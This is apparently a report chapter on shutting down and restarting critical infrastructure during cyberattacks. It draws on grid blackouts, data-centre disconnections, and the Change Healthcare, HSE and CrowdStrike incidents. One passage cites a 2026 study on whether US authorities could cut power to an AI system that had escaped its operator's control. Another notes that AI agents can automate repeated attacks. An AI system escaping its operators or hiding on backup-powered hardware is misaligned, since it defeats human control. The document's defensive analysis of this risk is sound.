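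Electricity is one of the exceptions. If the president declares a grid security emergency, such as a cyberattack, the energy secretary may order grid companies to take protective measures for up to 15 days at a time. Australia's government has broader powers. Since 2021 it has been able to direct a critical infrastructure operator to act during a serious cyber incident or, as a last resort, have the Australian Signals Directorate intervene in the operator's systems. The directorate is not a regulator, and making any of *CI Fortify* mandatory would be up to the Department of Home Affairs. Raieste and colleagues want regulators to have the authority to suspend an unsafe service or force it into a fallback mode.

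These powers rarely help in the first hour, because officials must learn of the attack, agree that it qualifies and reach the operator. Even then, an order may be hard to carry out. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (2026), Colgan, Bradley and colleagues examined whether American authorities could cut the electricity to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control, and concluded that neither federal nor state officials could legally do so quickly. If the companies refused, the realistic route would be a court order, which takes time. Officials would also have to find the hardware, which is difficult because running a model takes far less computing power than training it and can be done at smaller, less visible sites. Backup generators and batteries could then keep the site running. In two recent cases, data centres kept running after losing their grid connection.

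An operator should therefore plan on having to make the decision itself, and on the attacker's machines staying switched on.

### Rehearsing the order and the cut

In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through an invented attack. It takes an afternoon and puts no service at risk. It shows whether people agree on who may give the order, which organisers can test by declaring the named person unreachable. Timing the exercise makes it more useful. Organisers could hand out clues at the pace of the attack on the internet provider and note when somebody orders a cut. Rapid7, a security company, suggests removing the login system and cloud email from the scenario, and practising without Slack, Outlook or Teams. Some exercises should have a harmless cause, or staff will learn to shut down every time.

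Discussing a cut cannot show whether it works. The NCSC's chief technology officer for economy and society, identified only as Ralph B, advises organisations to rehearse shutdown and restart, and considers realistic simulations more useful than tabletop exercises (Infosecurity Magazine). The next step is a partial cut, such as closing remote access to one site on a quiet morning. This shows how long the cut takes, whether an old modem still provides a way in, and how much work staff must do by hand. It can miss problems with a service that several sites share.

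A full isolation test cuts off all vital systems at once and shows whether they can run alone. It is also the test most likely to cause an outage, so operators should agree beforehand who may stop it and at what point. A test of a few hours reveals missing login servers but not expired certificates or exhausted staff. Running it over several days costs more. James Winebrenner of the security company Elisity, a critic quoted by ComplexDiscovery, says operators lack the investment to carry out such isolation at all.

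A few successful tests are only weak evidence that a cut will work. If a cut has worked in all three yearly tests, its chance of failing next time could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. Twelve successful monthly tests lower that limit to 22%. Mild cuts cause little enough disruption to practise monthly, which is a further reason to rely on them first.

Operators should also use the tests to check that they keep evidence during isolation. Many operators store their security logs with a cloud provider, and isolation cuts the connection to it. Unless the isolated systems save their own logs, there will be no record of what the intruder did after the connection was cut.

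## How one shutdown can cause others

An isolation test shows how disconnecting affects an operator's own systems, but shows little about how it affects the other operators that must take over the work or that depend on the service. When an operator disconnects to protect itself, its load moves to others. If they then disconnect to protect themselves, the result is a cascade, in which one outage or disconnection causes the next.

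Suppose five companies each process 20% of a country's medical claims, and each could handle 25%. If one shuts down, the other four can absorb its work by running at full capacity. If a second shuts down, the remaining three would each have to process a third of all claims, more than they can handle. The outcome then depends on whether they can turn work away.

| Companies shut down | Load on each remaining company | Claims processed if the rest cap their load | Claims processed if they accept everything and fail |
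|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| One | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Two | 33% | 75% | 0% |
| Three | 50% | 50% | 0% |

In the last column, the number of shutdowns has grown from two to five, although each company acted sensibly from its own point of view. The second company to shut down may not have known that the first had. Trading firms withdrew from the market in much the same way during the flash crash, each for good reasons. Power grids provide the best-documented cases because investigators can time each disconnection to the second.

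### Overloaded lines in August 2003

On 14 August 2003 a blackout hit parts of eight US states and Ontario, an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces it to northern Ohio, where the power company FirstEnergy's control-room alarms had failed. From 15:05, several of the company's main lines touched untrimmed trees, and protective relays switched them off. The power they had carried moved to other lines.

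At 16:05:57 the Sammis-Star power line tripped, though it had no fault. Its relay divided voltage by current, and a low result normally means a short circuit. If the voltage falls to 80% of normal and the current doubles, the result falls to 40% of normal, so an overloaded line can give the same reading as a distant short circuit.

Over the next five minutes, relays with similar settings switched off another thirteen important lines. Each loss added to the load on the remaining lines. When the main route into Cleveland and Toledo from the south and west failed at 16:09:06, the power flow from Michigan into northern Ohio jumped from 200 MW to 2,300 MW. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units at 265 power stations had shut down.

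The relays had worked as designed. The task force concluded that they did not cause the blackout but greatly expanded and accelerated it. Without those trips, each overloaded line might have kept running for 20 to 30 minutes before it heated up and sagged into an object below. One line did last 20 minutes at 160% to 180% of its normal rating. Operators might then have had between 15 minutes and an hour to notice the problem and disconnect some customers in Ohio to save the rest. They might not have used the time well, since they had already missed an hour of trouble.

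The main difficulty in applying the grid's experience to cyberattacks is that slower disconnection, which would have helped the operators in 2003, would also help an intruder moving between machines.

Disconnection also ended the cascade, which could not spread further once the north-east had separated completely from the rest of the eastern grid. Most of New England and Canada's Maritime Provinces kept their power because they had enough generation inside their own island. Much of the rest of the separated area did not have enough generation and lost power.

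### Rising voltage in Spain and Portugal, April 2025

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 was the first in Europe to begin with too much voltage. Generators can hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the energy that moves back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. When a generator that is absorbing reactive power disconnects, voltage rises at nearby generators, which may then disconnect too.

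ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) lists three large losses of generation:

- 12:32:57: 355 MW in Granada
- 12:33:16: 727 MW in Badajoz
- 12:33:17: 928 MW in Segovia, Huelva, Badajoz, Seville and Cáceres

These losses total 2,010 MW in 20 seconds, about 8% of the 25,638 MW that, according to Digital Substation, Spain later lost. At 12:33:19 the peninsula's grid lost synchronization with the rest of Europe, and by 12:33:21 its alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

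Automatic load shedding started in both countries, as it should when frequency falls, but it could not stop the collapse. Voltage was already too high, and disconnecting customers tends to raise it further by lightening the load on power lines. An emergency measure that works against one kind of cascade may therefore be useless against another.

The panel found no single cause, but two of the factors concern when generators disconnect to protect themselves. Spain let its 400 kV network run at up to 435 kV, close to the level at which generators disconnect, while Portugal's limit was 420 kV. Modern Power Systems reports a reading of 435.4 kV at one of the early trips. Many generators also had protection settings that did not meet requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. Operators had equipment that could have lowered the voltage, but they switched it by hand, and about 42% of its capacity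 was still unconnected at 12:32.

### Data centres that left together

In the Virginia cases, customers disconnected themselves from the grid. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a failed lightning arrestor caused a fault on a 230 kV line. The line's automatic switches tried to reconnect it several times, which produced six faults in 82 seconds, each lasting less than a tenth of a second. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* found that data centres in the area responded by moving about 1,500 MW of load to their own batteries and generators.

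Most of that load dropped off the grid in one step. Many of the data centres counted disturbances and typically switched to backup power after three within a minute, staying on it until somebody reconnected them by hand. The third disturbance came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW disconnected at that moment. The load was spread over about 60 connections at 25 to 30 substations, according to Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*, and no single connection lost more than 85 MW. Any one of these losses would have mattered little alone, but they happened together because the data centres followed the same rule.

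The grid withstood that event, but a similar one on 22 July 2026 was more than twice as large. A conductor pulled out of its fitting on another 230 kV line in Virginia. According to Wharton's (2026) *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, 2,970 MW of data-centre load disconnected at 07:56:33 and another 1,099 MW at 07:57:40. The first disconnection raised the voltage, which caused the second in a short cascade.

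PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, puts the total at about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the two waves combined. It brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs its operating committee, said the data centres were disconnecting too early, because the grid had cleared the fault normally.

### Change Healthcare and the services that depended on it

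A shutdown can also cause others when organizations depend on the service that stops, even if none of them is overloaded. Change Healthcare, part of the American company UnitedHealth Group, passes claims and payments between hospitals, doctors, pharmacies and insurers. It was handling 15 billion transactions a year when criminals encrypted its systems on 21 February 2024.

UnitedHealth did not know how the intruders had got in, so it immediately cut its connections to Change's data centres. In *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (Witty, 2024), the chief executive told Congress that the shutdown was "extremely disruptive" but right, and that there had never been any evidence of spread beyond Change. This could mean that the shutdown contained the attack, or that the intruders never had a way into the rest of the company. They had been inside Change's systems since 12 February and had copied data before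 the shutdown.

Much of the service would have stopped anyway, because the criminals had encrypted the systems before UnitedHealth cut the connections. The survey figures below therefore measure the effects of losing a shared service, and how much UnitedHealth's decision added to those effects is unknown.

| Survey | Who answered | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| American Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Having Significant Disruptions on Patient Care, Hospitals’ Finances* (2024) | Nearly 1,000 hospitals, 9–12 March | 94% reported financial harm; 74% reported a direct effect on patient care; 67% found it difficult or very difficult to switch to another claims processor |
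| American Medical Association's *Change Healthcare cyberattack impact* (2024) | Over 1,400 people, mostly from small practices, 26 March – 3 April | 80% lost revenue from unpaid claims; 55% used personal funds for practice expenses; 31% could not make payroll; 15% cut office hours |

The second survey was informal, and struggling practices had more reason to answer it, so its percentages are probably too high for American practices as a whole. The hospital survey may have the same bias to a lesser degree. Still, the hospitals' difficulties were widespread almost three weeks after the attack, even though nothing was wrong with their own computers.

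This cascade was financial. A practice could keep treating patients without sending claims, but it could not pay its staff for long. That delay gave people time to intervene, which no operator had in Spain. UnitedHealth sent transactions to Change's competitors and had advanced more than $6.5 billion to healthcare providers by 26 April. Pharmacies recovered sooner than practices, and 99% of them could process claims again by 7 March.

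Hospitals also had to decide whether to cut their own links. Within days of the attack, their national association advised hospitals that had been disrupted or might have been exposed to consider disconnecting from Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes Change. If Witty is right that the attack never reached the rest of Optum, cutting links to the rest of Optum protected nobody. But no hospital could have known that in February, and the same advice had given thousands of them a reason to disconnect.

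### The outages of November 2026

In November 2026, a run of outages affected Microsoft 365, two airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, among others. Many people suspected an attack. ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told lawmakers they were separate outages "associated with maintenance and technical changes". The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is AI Breaking the Internet?* says the apparent cause was the effort to patch flaws that AI had found.

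The evidence that the outages were not caused by an attack looks stronger than the evidence that urgent patching was their common cause. *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Clayton linked the NSA's outage to patches for the web language PHP. But JPMorgan blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. On 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration halted takeoffs nationwide after a project to replace copper cables with optical fibre flooded its network with data and overwhelmed an older system. Vasant Dhar of New York University complained that "no one has fully explained anything" beyond the fact that patches had caused outages.

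The published explanations describe mostly separate failures, with two partial exceptions. At the aviation agency, one part of a network overloaded another, and JPMorgan's trouble caused online delays at several other large banks. The outages are better evidence of what happens when many operators work under the same pressure. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* that former security officials warned that rushing to fix flaws can itself increase downtime.

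### When one warning reaches a whole sector

None of these operators disconnected because of a shared warning, but a whole sector easily could. If a government announced that attackers were exploiting a flaw in software that all five claims companies use, each company would have the same reason to shut down on the same morning.

Shared triggers make simultaneous shutdowns much more common. For illustration, if each of a sector's five companies shuts down on 1% of days for reasons of its own, two or more will be down together on only about one day in 1,000. If all five rely on the same warning service or security product, and it triggers a shutdown on 1% of days, the whole sector will be down on one day in 100.

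The break-even probability also changes each time a company shuts down. In the worked example, a shutdown lasts 48 hours, restarting costs £10 million, and the shutdown prevents £420 million of losses if the intrusion is real. Suppose the public loses £2 million for every hour that nobody handles one company's 20% share.

When the first company shuts down, the other four take its work, so the public loses almost no service. C is then only the £10 million cost of restarting, and the break-even is about 2%. When a second company shuts down, a quarter of all claims go unprocessed, which costs £2.5 million an hour. C rises to £130 million and the break-even to 31%. If the second shutdown also brings down the other three companies for the same 48 hours, C is £490 million, and that shutdown isn't worthwhile even if the intrusion is certain.

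The second company is unlikely to work this out, because it may not know how close its competitors are to their limits, and most of the extra harm falls on other people. An attacker could exploit this by provoking two companies to halt, which would stop all five if the other three could not cap their load.

### Five remedies and what they cost in speed

#### Spare capacity

If k out of n equal providers may shut down, each remaining one must be able to carry n / (n − k) times its normal load. With five providers, that is 1.25 times the normal load if one shuts down and 1.67 times if two do. With ten providers, two could shut down and the others would need to carry only 1.25 times their normal load. A sector with many small providers therefore needs less spare capacity than one with a few large ones, unless the same warning makes them all shut down.

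Spare capacity costs money but doesn't slow the response to an attack. It can speed up containment, because an operator whose customers can go elsewhere has less reason to hesitate to shut down. But customers have to be able to reach that capacity. More than a month after the Change attack, 48% of the practices that answered the doctors' survey had engaged another claims processor, and one reported a set-up cost of about $10,000. The American Hospital Association found that the harm varied with hospitals' cash reserves, their reliance on Change and whether they had a second supplier. Customers must set up a second supplier before the attack, which adds a connection to record and, if necessary, cut.

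When capacity runs out, a cap on new work keeps the remaining providers running. Similarly, the task force on the 2003 blackout said that automatic load shedding in north-east Ohio might have cut enough demand to reduce or prevent the later overloads. A claims company could limit its load by accepting pharmacy claims and postponing the rest.

#### Staggered cuts

Operators can take turns going offline, with each returning before the next leaves. Suppose each of the five claims companies needs four hours offline to install an urgent patch. If they go one at a time, they finish in 20 hours and the service never stops, but the last company waits 16 hours with the flaw open. If attackers have a 1% chance of breaking into each waiting company every hour, the expected number of break-ins is about 0.4. If all five patched at once, they would avoid that risk but stop every claim for four hours.

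Companies can therefore reasonably take turns shutting down when they know of a weakness, but waiting is dangerous for a company that knows it has an intruder. If e halves every 30 minutes, it is below 1% after four hours, so a company with an intruder should shut down first, whatever the schedule.

Staggering shutdowns has a much smaller downside when a shared rule about harmless events triggers them. If the Virginia data centres had disconnected after different numbers of faults, instead of all after three, they would have been less likely to disconnect at the same instant. Their batteries could have carried the equipment through the faults, which lasted a fraction of a second.

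#### Notice to dependants

People and organisations that depend on a service need to know that it is shutting down, how long it may be offline and what to do meanwhile. In a follow-up survey by the American Medical Association (2024), 84% of respondents said UnitedHealth and its subsidiaries were giving them no information, or inaccurate information, about when services would return. The DWP did better in one respect, telling claimants in a notice the next morning that regular payments would continue.

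In the worked example, giving dependants ten minutes' warning before the cut would raise the break-even for the full shutdown from 25% to 32%. It might also alert an intruder who is reading the company's email. An operator can largely avoid these problems by telling dependants in advance what each isolation stage would mean for them, then sending a short message at the moment of the cut. For hospitals and others who could come to harm within minutes, a few minutes' warning won't be enough, so the operator should work out beforehand how to keep the connection running or replace it.

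#### Sector coordination

With a shared list of which operators were offline, which were about to go offline and how much capacity remained, the second claims company could have seen what its own shutdown would do. An industry body or regulator could keep this list. It could also word its warnings so that they don't send everyone offline together, for instance by recommending that operators close remote access immediately but report before stopping a service.

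If operators only have to report a shutdown, coordination takes a minute or two, and a colleague can do it while the engineers shut the system down. If they need permission, a twenty-minute wait would raise the break-even to 40%. An attacker could use the shared list to choose when to provoke a shutdown, so the organiser has to protect it. Operators also need a way to reach the list when their own networks are down.

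#### Limits on how much may disconnect at once

Grid authorities are moving towards requiring data centres and similar loads to stay connected during brief disturbances. In July 2026 federal regulators ordered NERC to propose mandatory standards for these customers by 31 December. The first set will not include these "ride-through" requirements. PJM expects them in 2027. In 2019 it approved voluntary ride-through guidelines for generators such as wind and solar plants, after they too had disconnected during minor faults.

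For the five claims companies, the equivalent would be a rule that only one may stop its service at a time unless a coordinator agrees. Of the remedies, this one slows containment the most, because it may prevent the second company from containing an intruder. The company could still revoke stolen credentials and close remote access, but in the worked example, if the intrusion is real, those milder measures avert £180 million less than a shutdown would.

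Such a limit also gives the only place to the first company to shut down, which may be responding to a false alarm. The coordinator would need the power to bring that company back early, or to let a second one shut down if its evidence is stronger. A limit makes most sense when companies stop whole services in response to a general warning. It should not cover isolating individual networks, and it would not have applied to Colonial Pipeline, where the problem was that no other supplier could quickly replace so much fuel.

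## Restarting without letting the attacker back in

An operator can stop a service in minutes by opening enough switches, but restarting it may take months. Staff have to close the switches again in an order that works, when most of the equipment depends on other equipment that is also off. After an attack, they have to do this without knowing for certain what the intruder left behind. For example, if the intruder set up five ways back in and investigators have an independent 90% chance of finding each one, they have only a 59% chance of finding all five.

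Power engineers have prepared for restarts from nothing for decades, though usually without an intruder to worry about.

### A black start, step by step

A black start restarts a dead power grid from generators that need no outside electricity. Most power stations can't start this way because their pumps, fans and controls need outside power. *Hydropower Plants as Black Start Resources* (Gracia, O'Connor and colleagues, 2019) puts start-up power at 7–8% of capacity for nuclear and other steam-driven stations, 1.5–2% for gas turbines and 0.5–1% for hydroelectric plants. This helps explain why hydropower provides about 40% of American black-start units but only about 10% of generating capacity.

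Immediately after a blackout, operators may not know which switches are open or which lines are damaged, so they begin by finding out what still works. In PJM's training slides, *System Restoration* (2020), the first step is to check that operators can still reach power stations, substations and neighbouring grids.

A small diesel generator then starts the first station. A 1 MW generator can start a 100 MW hydroelectric unit, which can supply the 35 to 40 MW that a 500 MW coal-fired station needs. Operators add a second generator as soon as they can, in case the first one fails.

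To reach the next station, engineers energise the lines and transformers in between. A long line with little demand on it raises the voltage, which can trip the generator feeding it, so they study each switching operation beforehand. Ramasubramanian, Baker and colleagues warn in *Distribution Feeder and Critical Load Blackstart and Restoration using Inverter Based Resources* that a grid in this state is weak. A step that would go unnoticed on a normal day can cause large swings in voltage and frequency and undo the restoration so far.

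Operators reconnect customers during the restart because generators need demand to stay stable. Equipment needed for the restart, such as control centres and the compressors that keep gas flowing to power stations, comes before hospitals and water plants. Operators add demand in small blocks. In an exercise from PJM's *System Restoration* (2025), generators with a combined capacity of 1,500 MW are running at 59.9 Hz, just under the normal 60 Hz, and the largest permitted block is 75 MW, or 5% of capacity. The generators' controls let the frequency fall by 5%, or 3 Hz, between no load and full load, so adding 75 MW lowers it by 0.15 Hz, to 59.75 Hz. Operators can offset the dip by letting the frequency rise slightly first.

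Customers also use more power than usual when it returns after a long outage. Fridges, heaters and air conditioners normally switch on at different times, but now they all start together, and their electric motors draw a surge as they do. According to Gracia and colleagues, demand can reach ten times its normal level for two to four seconds, then up to twice normal before it settles after about 30 minutes. A block that normally uses 75 MW might therefore draw 150 MW, so a careful operator would reconnect only about 37 MW of normal demand at a time. If generation cannot keep up, the island may go dark and operators would have to begin again. *Evaluating the Magnitude and Duration of Cold Load Pick-up* (2016) suggests reconnecting each local line in sections to limit the surge.

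After a large blackout, several stations each build their own island, and operators then join the islands. The voltage, frequency and timing of the alternating current have to match on both sides. If one island runs at 50 Hz and the other at 50.1 Hz, their waves line up for a moment every ten seconds. Connecting them at the wrong moment sends a large current between them, which can damage generators. So operators make the two frequencies nearly equal, then close the switch as the waves align.

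### How long grids take to recover

The restart of Spain and Portugal in April 2025, after rising voltage had blacked out both countries, has one of the best-recorded timelines. Spain had help from its neighbours. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, energised its first substation from France at 12:43, ten minutes after the collapse (Red Eléctrica, 2025). By 15:30 it had eight black-start islands, according to Power Peak Digest. Around 23:00 it was meeting about 51% of demand (Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues, 2025, *Blackout and System Restoration on the Iberian Peninsula*). All its substations were live by 04:00 the next day, and 99.95% of demand was back by 07:00.

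Portugal had a worse start because its two black-start power stations failed at first and succeeded only at 16:11 and 17:26, Spanish time, according to ENTSO-E (2025). A line from Spain came back at 18:36 and sped up the restoration.

| Blackout | Time to restore |
|---|---|
| North-eastern US and Ontario, 1965 | Up to 13 hours |
| Tokyo, 1987 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Florida, 2008 (stayed connected to the wider grid) | 3 hours |
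| Western Ukraine, 2015 (cyberattack) | About 3 hours |
| South Australia, 2016 | About 7½ hours for most customers |
| Portugal, 2025 | About 12 hours |
| Spain, 2025 | About 15½ hours for the transmission grid |

pv Europe reports that the expert panel on the Iberian blackout credited the recovery partly to thorough procedures and fallback strategies. The fallbacks mattered because black-start units often fail. In South Australia, both contracted units failed even though they had passed tests within the year. One could not start with the switching sequence that staff used, and the other broke down after 15 seconds. Digital Substation reports a call in the Iberian case for mandatory tests every three years, or after significant changes to the equipment. Given the Australian experience, that seems too seldom, and a planner should assume that at least one unit will fail.

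The Ukrainian outage, the only one in the table that an intruder caused, was much shorter than the full recovery. The attackers opened switches at about 30 substations, deleted files and flooded the call centre with phone calls to delay the response. Staff restored power within hours by operating the substations by hand, but the control centres were still not fully working more than two months later.

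### Three computer restarts

Networks usually take much longer than grids to recover. One of the three cases below had no attacker, so it shows how much of the delay comes from repair work alone.

| | Irish health service | CrowdStrike update | Jaguar Land Rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 14 May 2021 | 19 July 2024 | About 1 September 2025 |
| What stopped the systems | Ransomware, then a shutdown by the operator | A faulty security update | A shutdown by the company after an attack |
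| Scale | 70,000 devices at about 4,000 sites | About 8.5 million Windows computers | Car factories that normally build about 1,000 vehicles a day |
| Recovery | 47% of servers decrypted after a month, all after 130 days | Over 97% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors online after six days, about 99% after ten | Production began to restart on 8 October and was normal by mid-November |
| Cost | About €80 million in spending by late 2022 | An estimated $5.4 billion for Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft | An estimated £1.9 billion to the UK economy |

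The costs are not comparable, because the Irish figure covers one organisation's spending and the others estimate losses across many companies.

CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, but most of the crashed computers could not stay on long enough to receive the correction. Somebody usually had to start each one in a special mode and delete a file. Many computers had encrypted disks and needed a 48-digit recovery key, which some organisations had stored on servers that had also crashed. At 15 minutes a machine, 50 technicians would each need to work 50 hours to repair 10,000 computers.

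Starting the machines was not always enough. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its loss at about $500 million, partly because its crew-scheduling software could not catch up with the backlog of changes. Such a backlog resembles the surge in demand when power returns. Suppose a benefits site is down for 48 hours and half of its usual visitors come back later, leaving a backlog of 24 hours of normal work. The site clears it in two days if it can handle 1.5 times its normal load, and in five days if it can handle 1.2 times. An operator can let people back in groups, for instance by region, as a grid operator reconnects demand in blocks.

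The Irish restart involved both an enormous repair job and an intruder. The Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health services, commissioned an independent review of the attack, PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021). Attackers ran the Conti ransomware at one in the morning, and in response the HSE switched off all its IT systems and disconnected the national health network from the internet. Hospitals lost access to patient records, laboratory systems, email and networked phones. The Stack reports that 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled services, from surgery to radiotherapy.

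On 20 May the attackers posted a link to a key that would decrypt the files, and the HSE's specialists confirmed the next day that it worked. Even with the key, the HSE needed until 21 September to recover all its servers and 1,075 of its 1,087 applications. PwC thinks it highly likely that without the key recovery would have taken considerably longer and some data would have been lost, because the HSE copied its backups to offline tape only periodically. *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), by Ireland's state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, compares the HSE's figures with averages for such incidents. The HSE took 57 days to detect the attack, against an average of 207, but 130 days to restore service, against an average of 70.

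Jaguar Land Rover has published far less about its recovery and how the attackers got in, but it did announce the order in which it restored systems. By 25 September it had restored some of its capacity to pay suppliers, and it was bringing back its parts warehouse and the system for processing vehicle sales. The factories followed about two weeks later. The order was sensible because suppliers were running out of money, garages needed parts, and a factory can't do much without suppliers or parts.

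### The order of rebuilding

Restarting a network involves steps similar to those of a black start, but staff must first find out how and when the intruder got in. They should copy the affected disks and logs before wiping anything, because rebuilding a machine destroys the evidence on it. The HSE's investigators traced the attack to a workstation where somebody had opened a malicious spreadsheet on 18 March, eight weeks before the ransomware ran.

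Knowing when the attackers reached each system helps an operator choose a backup. A backup of the HSE's servers from before 18 March would have been safe from this intruder but would have lacked 57 days of records. Investigators found that the attackers first compromised those servers on 7 May, so a backup from 6 May would probably have been clean too and would have lacked only about a week. Without a reliable timeline, an operator has to choose between losing records and risking the return of the intruder's tools. It can reduce this tradeoff by reinstalling programs from their original source and restoring only data from the latest backup, after checking the data for changes.

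Next, staff close the attacker's way in by installing the missing update, removing the stolen account or cutting off the compromised supplier, and then look for the same weakness elsewhere. Fixing the original weakness isn't enough if the intruder has since created accounts or installed remote-access tools.

Identity systems come first in the rebuild, because every other system relies on them to decide whom to admit. If staff restore a payroll server while the intruder can still forge logins, the intruder can get into that server too. Staff need to replace the key that signs Windows login tickets twice, because Windows continues to accept the previous one. The HSE recovered its main identity system within days. According to The Stack, this was the only part of its IT with a documented recovery plan, which suggests that the plan helped, although restoring one identity system is also less work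 than restoring a thousand applications.

After identity, the operator restores the services that the restart itself needs, such as name lookup, clocks, backups and security monitoring. The vital systems come next, then everything else in order of need. The HSE had no list of priority clinical systems, so its teams could not at first focus on the most urgent work. An operator that has listed its vital systems for isolation can use the same list in reverse.

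Both organisations need to agree before a link between them is restored, as when two islands of a power grid are reconnected. The attackers in Ireland moved from the HSE into several hospitals over a largely undivided national network. PwC found that no common minimum security rules applied to the organisations connected to it, so a hospital that had not fully removed the malware could have reinfected the rest.

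### Evidence for each reconnection

Grid operators wait until the frequency is steady before adding a block of demand, and a network team should likewise wait for specific evidence before moving to the next stage. The conditions below are a sample that an operator can adapt.

| Stage | Evidence that permits it | Sign that staff should disconnect again |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity systems, on a network with no outside links | Investigators can explain how and when the intruder entered; staff have closed that route, replaced the signing keys and confirmed each administrator in person | A login or new account that nobody can explain |
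| 2. Name lookup, clocks, backups and monitoring | Every machine reports to the monitoring system, and a harmless test attack sets off an alarm | A machine that stops reporting |
| 3. Vital systems | Clean reinstallation, current updates and a sample of records that matches paper or bank copies; for OT, engineers have compared each controller's program with a trusted copy | An attempt to connect to an unknown address |
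| 4. Links to suppliers and partners | The partner has met the same conditions, and the link carries only listed traffic | Traffic outside the list |
| 5. Public and remote access | Hired testers have tried the original way in, and likely variants, and failed | Reuse of an old password or a tool from the first attack |

New machines should go through stage 1 or 2 with no route to the internet. If malicious software restarts with a machine, its failed attempts to connect to the internet may then reveal it.

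A few days without alerts are weak evidence that the intruder is gone. Suppose staff think there is a 30% chance that the intruder still has a way in, and that monitoring would detect such an intruder on 20% of days. After three days without an alert, the chance is still about 18%, and after ten it is about 4%. A patient intruder may do nothing for weeks. Staff can find out sooner by running active tests, such as searching every machine for the tools used in the first attack.

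### Attackers who can afford to keep trying

Reconnecting a few days before the flaw is fixed can be a tolerable risk against an attacker who works by hand, but it can be much riskier against an automated one. For illustration, suppose an operator reconnects three days before the fix is ready, and each attempt on the open flaw has a 20% chance of success. An attacker who tries each target once a month has about a 10% chance of trying in those three days, so about a 2% chance of getting in. An automated system that tries every six hours makes 12 attempts. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹², or about 93%.

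Independence between attempts matters because an exact repeat of a failed attack will usually fail again. An AI agent can easily change its approach each time. The attacker also does not need to target the victim specifically. Someone scanning thousands of networks may find the reconnected server by chance, whether or not they caused the shutdown. Google has reported a system that turns a published fix into an attack. Such systems make this more likely, because others can soon exploit the flaw that let the first intruder in.

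Repetition helps defenders too, since many attempts are easier to detect than one, so monitoring should be running before public access returns. But the operator also has to disconnect quickly when monitoring detects an attack, and it may hesitate if it has just apologised for an outage. Before reconnecting, it should therefore agree that the person on duty can reverse any stage without asking. It should also keep an exposed system offline until any known flaw in it is fixed. If the vendor has no fix yet, the operator can keep the flawed part offline and restore the rest.

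### The pressure to reconnect early

Customers, ministers and unpaid suppliers want the service back, and the damage from staying off is visible every day, while the damage from reconnecting too soon is only a possibility. An exchange can reopen after a fixed 15 minutes, but an operator that promises a restart date may reach that date before it has evidence that reconnecting is safe. Jaguar Land Rover extended its production pause to 24 September and then to 1 October, which was awkward, but less so than a second shutdown would have been. It is safer to announce the time of the next update and the order in which services will return than a date for full restoration.

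The break-even rule also applies to deciding whether to stay offline for another day, which costs £48 million in the worked example. If an intruder's return would cost £600 million and another day of checks would cut its probability from 15% to 5%, waiting reduces the expected loss by £60 million, which is more than the day offline costs. If the next day of checks would cut the probability only from 5% to 3%, waiting reduces the expected loss by £12 million, and the operator should reconnect.

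Keeping the essential part running makes the second day of checks worthwhile too, because the smaller shutdown costs about £10 million a day. An operator that can deliver the most important payments or treat the sickest patients on isolated systems can therefore take more care with everything else.

The person who approves each stage of the restart should see the evidence and should not be responsible for the lost revenue. The operator's management still makes the decision and can overrule a cautious security team, but it should do so in writing and name the condition it is waiving.

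### The risks of staying isolated too long

Waiting to reconnect carries risks besides the lost service, and the Australian Signals Directorate tells operators to account for those risks both while they are disconnected and when they reconnect.

After three months of isolation, a network that normally updates monthly has missed three rounds of fixes, and attackers have had that long to study them. Reconnecting it directly would expose all the unpatched flaws at once. Staff can first connect the machines to a small separate network that otherwise contains only an update server, install the missed updates, and then move to the next stage.

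The machine that scans USB drives should get updates every day, from fresh discs if necessary. The first infected workstation at the HSE had gone more than a year without an antivirus update. An operator can also use fewer drives by moving data through one desk at fixed times.

After a shutdown, staff also have to enter the notes they made on paper. Irish hospital staff wrote on paper during the outage, and the hospitals that already relied on paper were arguably the best equipped to keep treating patients. A hospital that writes 3,000 entries a day for 20 days has 60,000 to type. At three minutes each, that is 3,000 hours, or 20 working days for 20 clerks. Until they finish, a doctor may see a record that omits a patient's latest test result or a new allergy. PwC's review, more than six months after the attack, still listed reconciling the medical data recorded during the outage as an urgent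 task. Operators can shorten this work by printing forms in advance that match the fields on the screen. They can also mark every restored record with the date of its last reliable entry, so that doctors know what may be missing.

The staff of an isolated service will wear out before its equipment does. Covering one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about four and a half people working 37.5 hours each, not counting holidays and illness. A control room that needs three people at a time therefore needs at least 14 in total. A company with eight trained operators can manage a few days of overtime but not three months. Exhausted staff are also more likely to plug in a forbidden modem, approve a login they should have questioned or reconnect the wrong cable. A company this short of operators should train more people, arrange in advance to borrow them from a neighbour, or plan for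 a shorter isolation.
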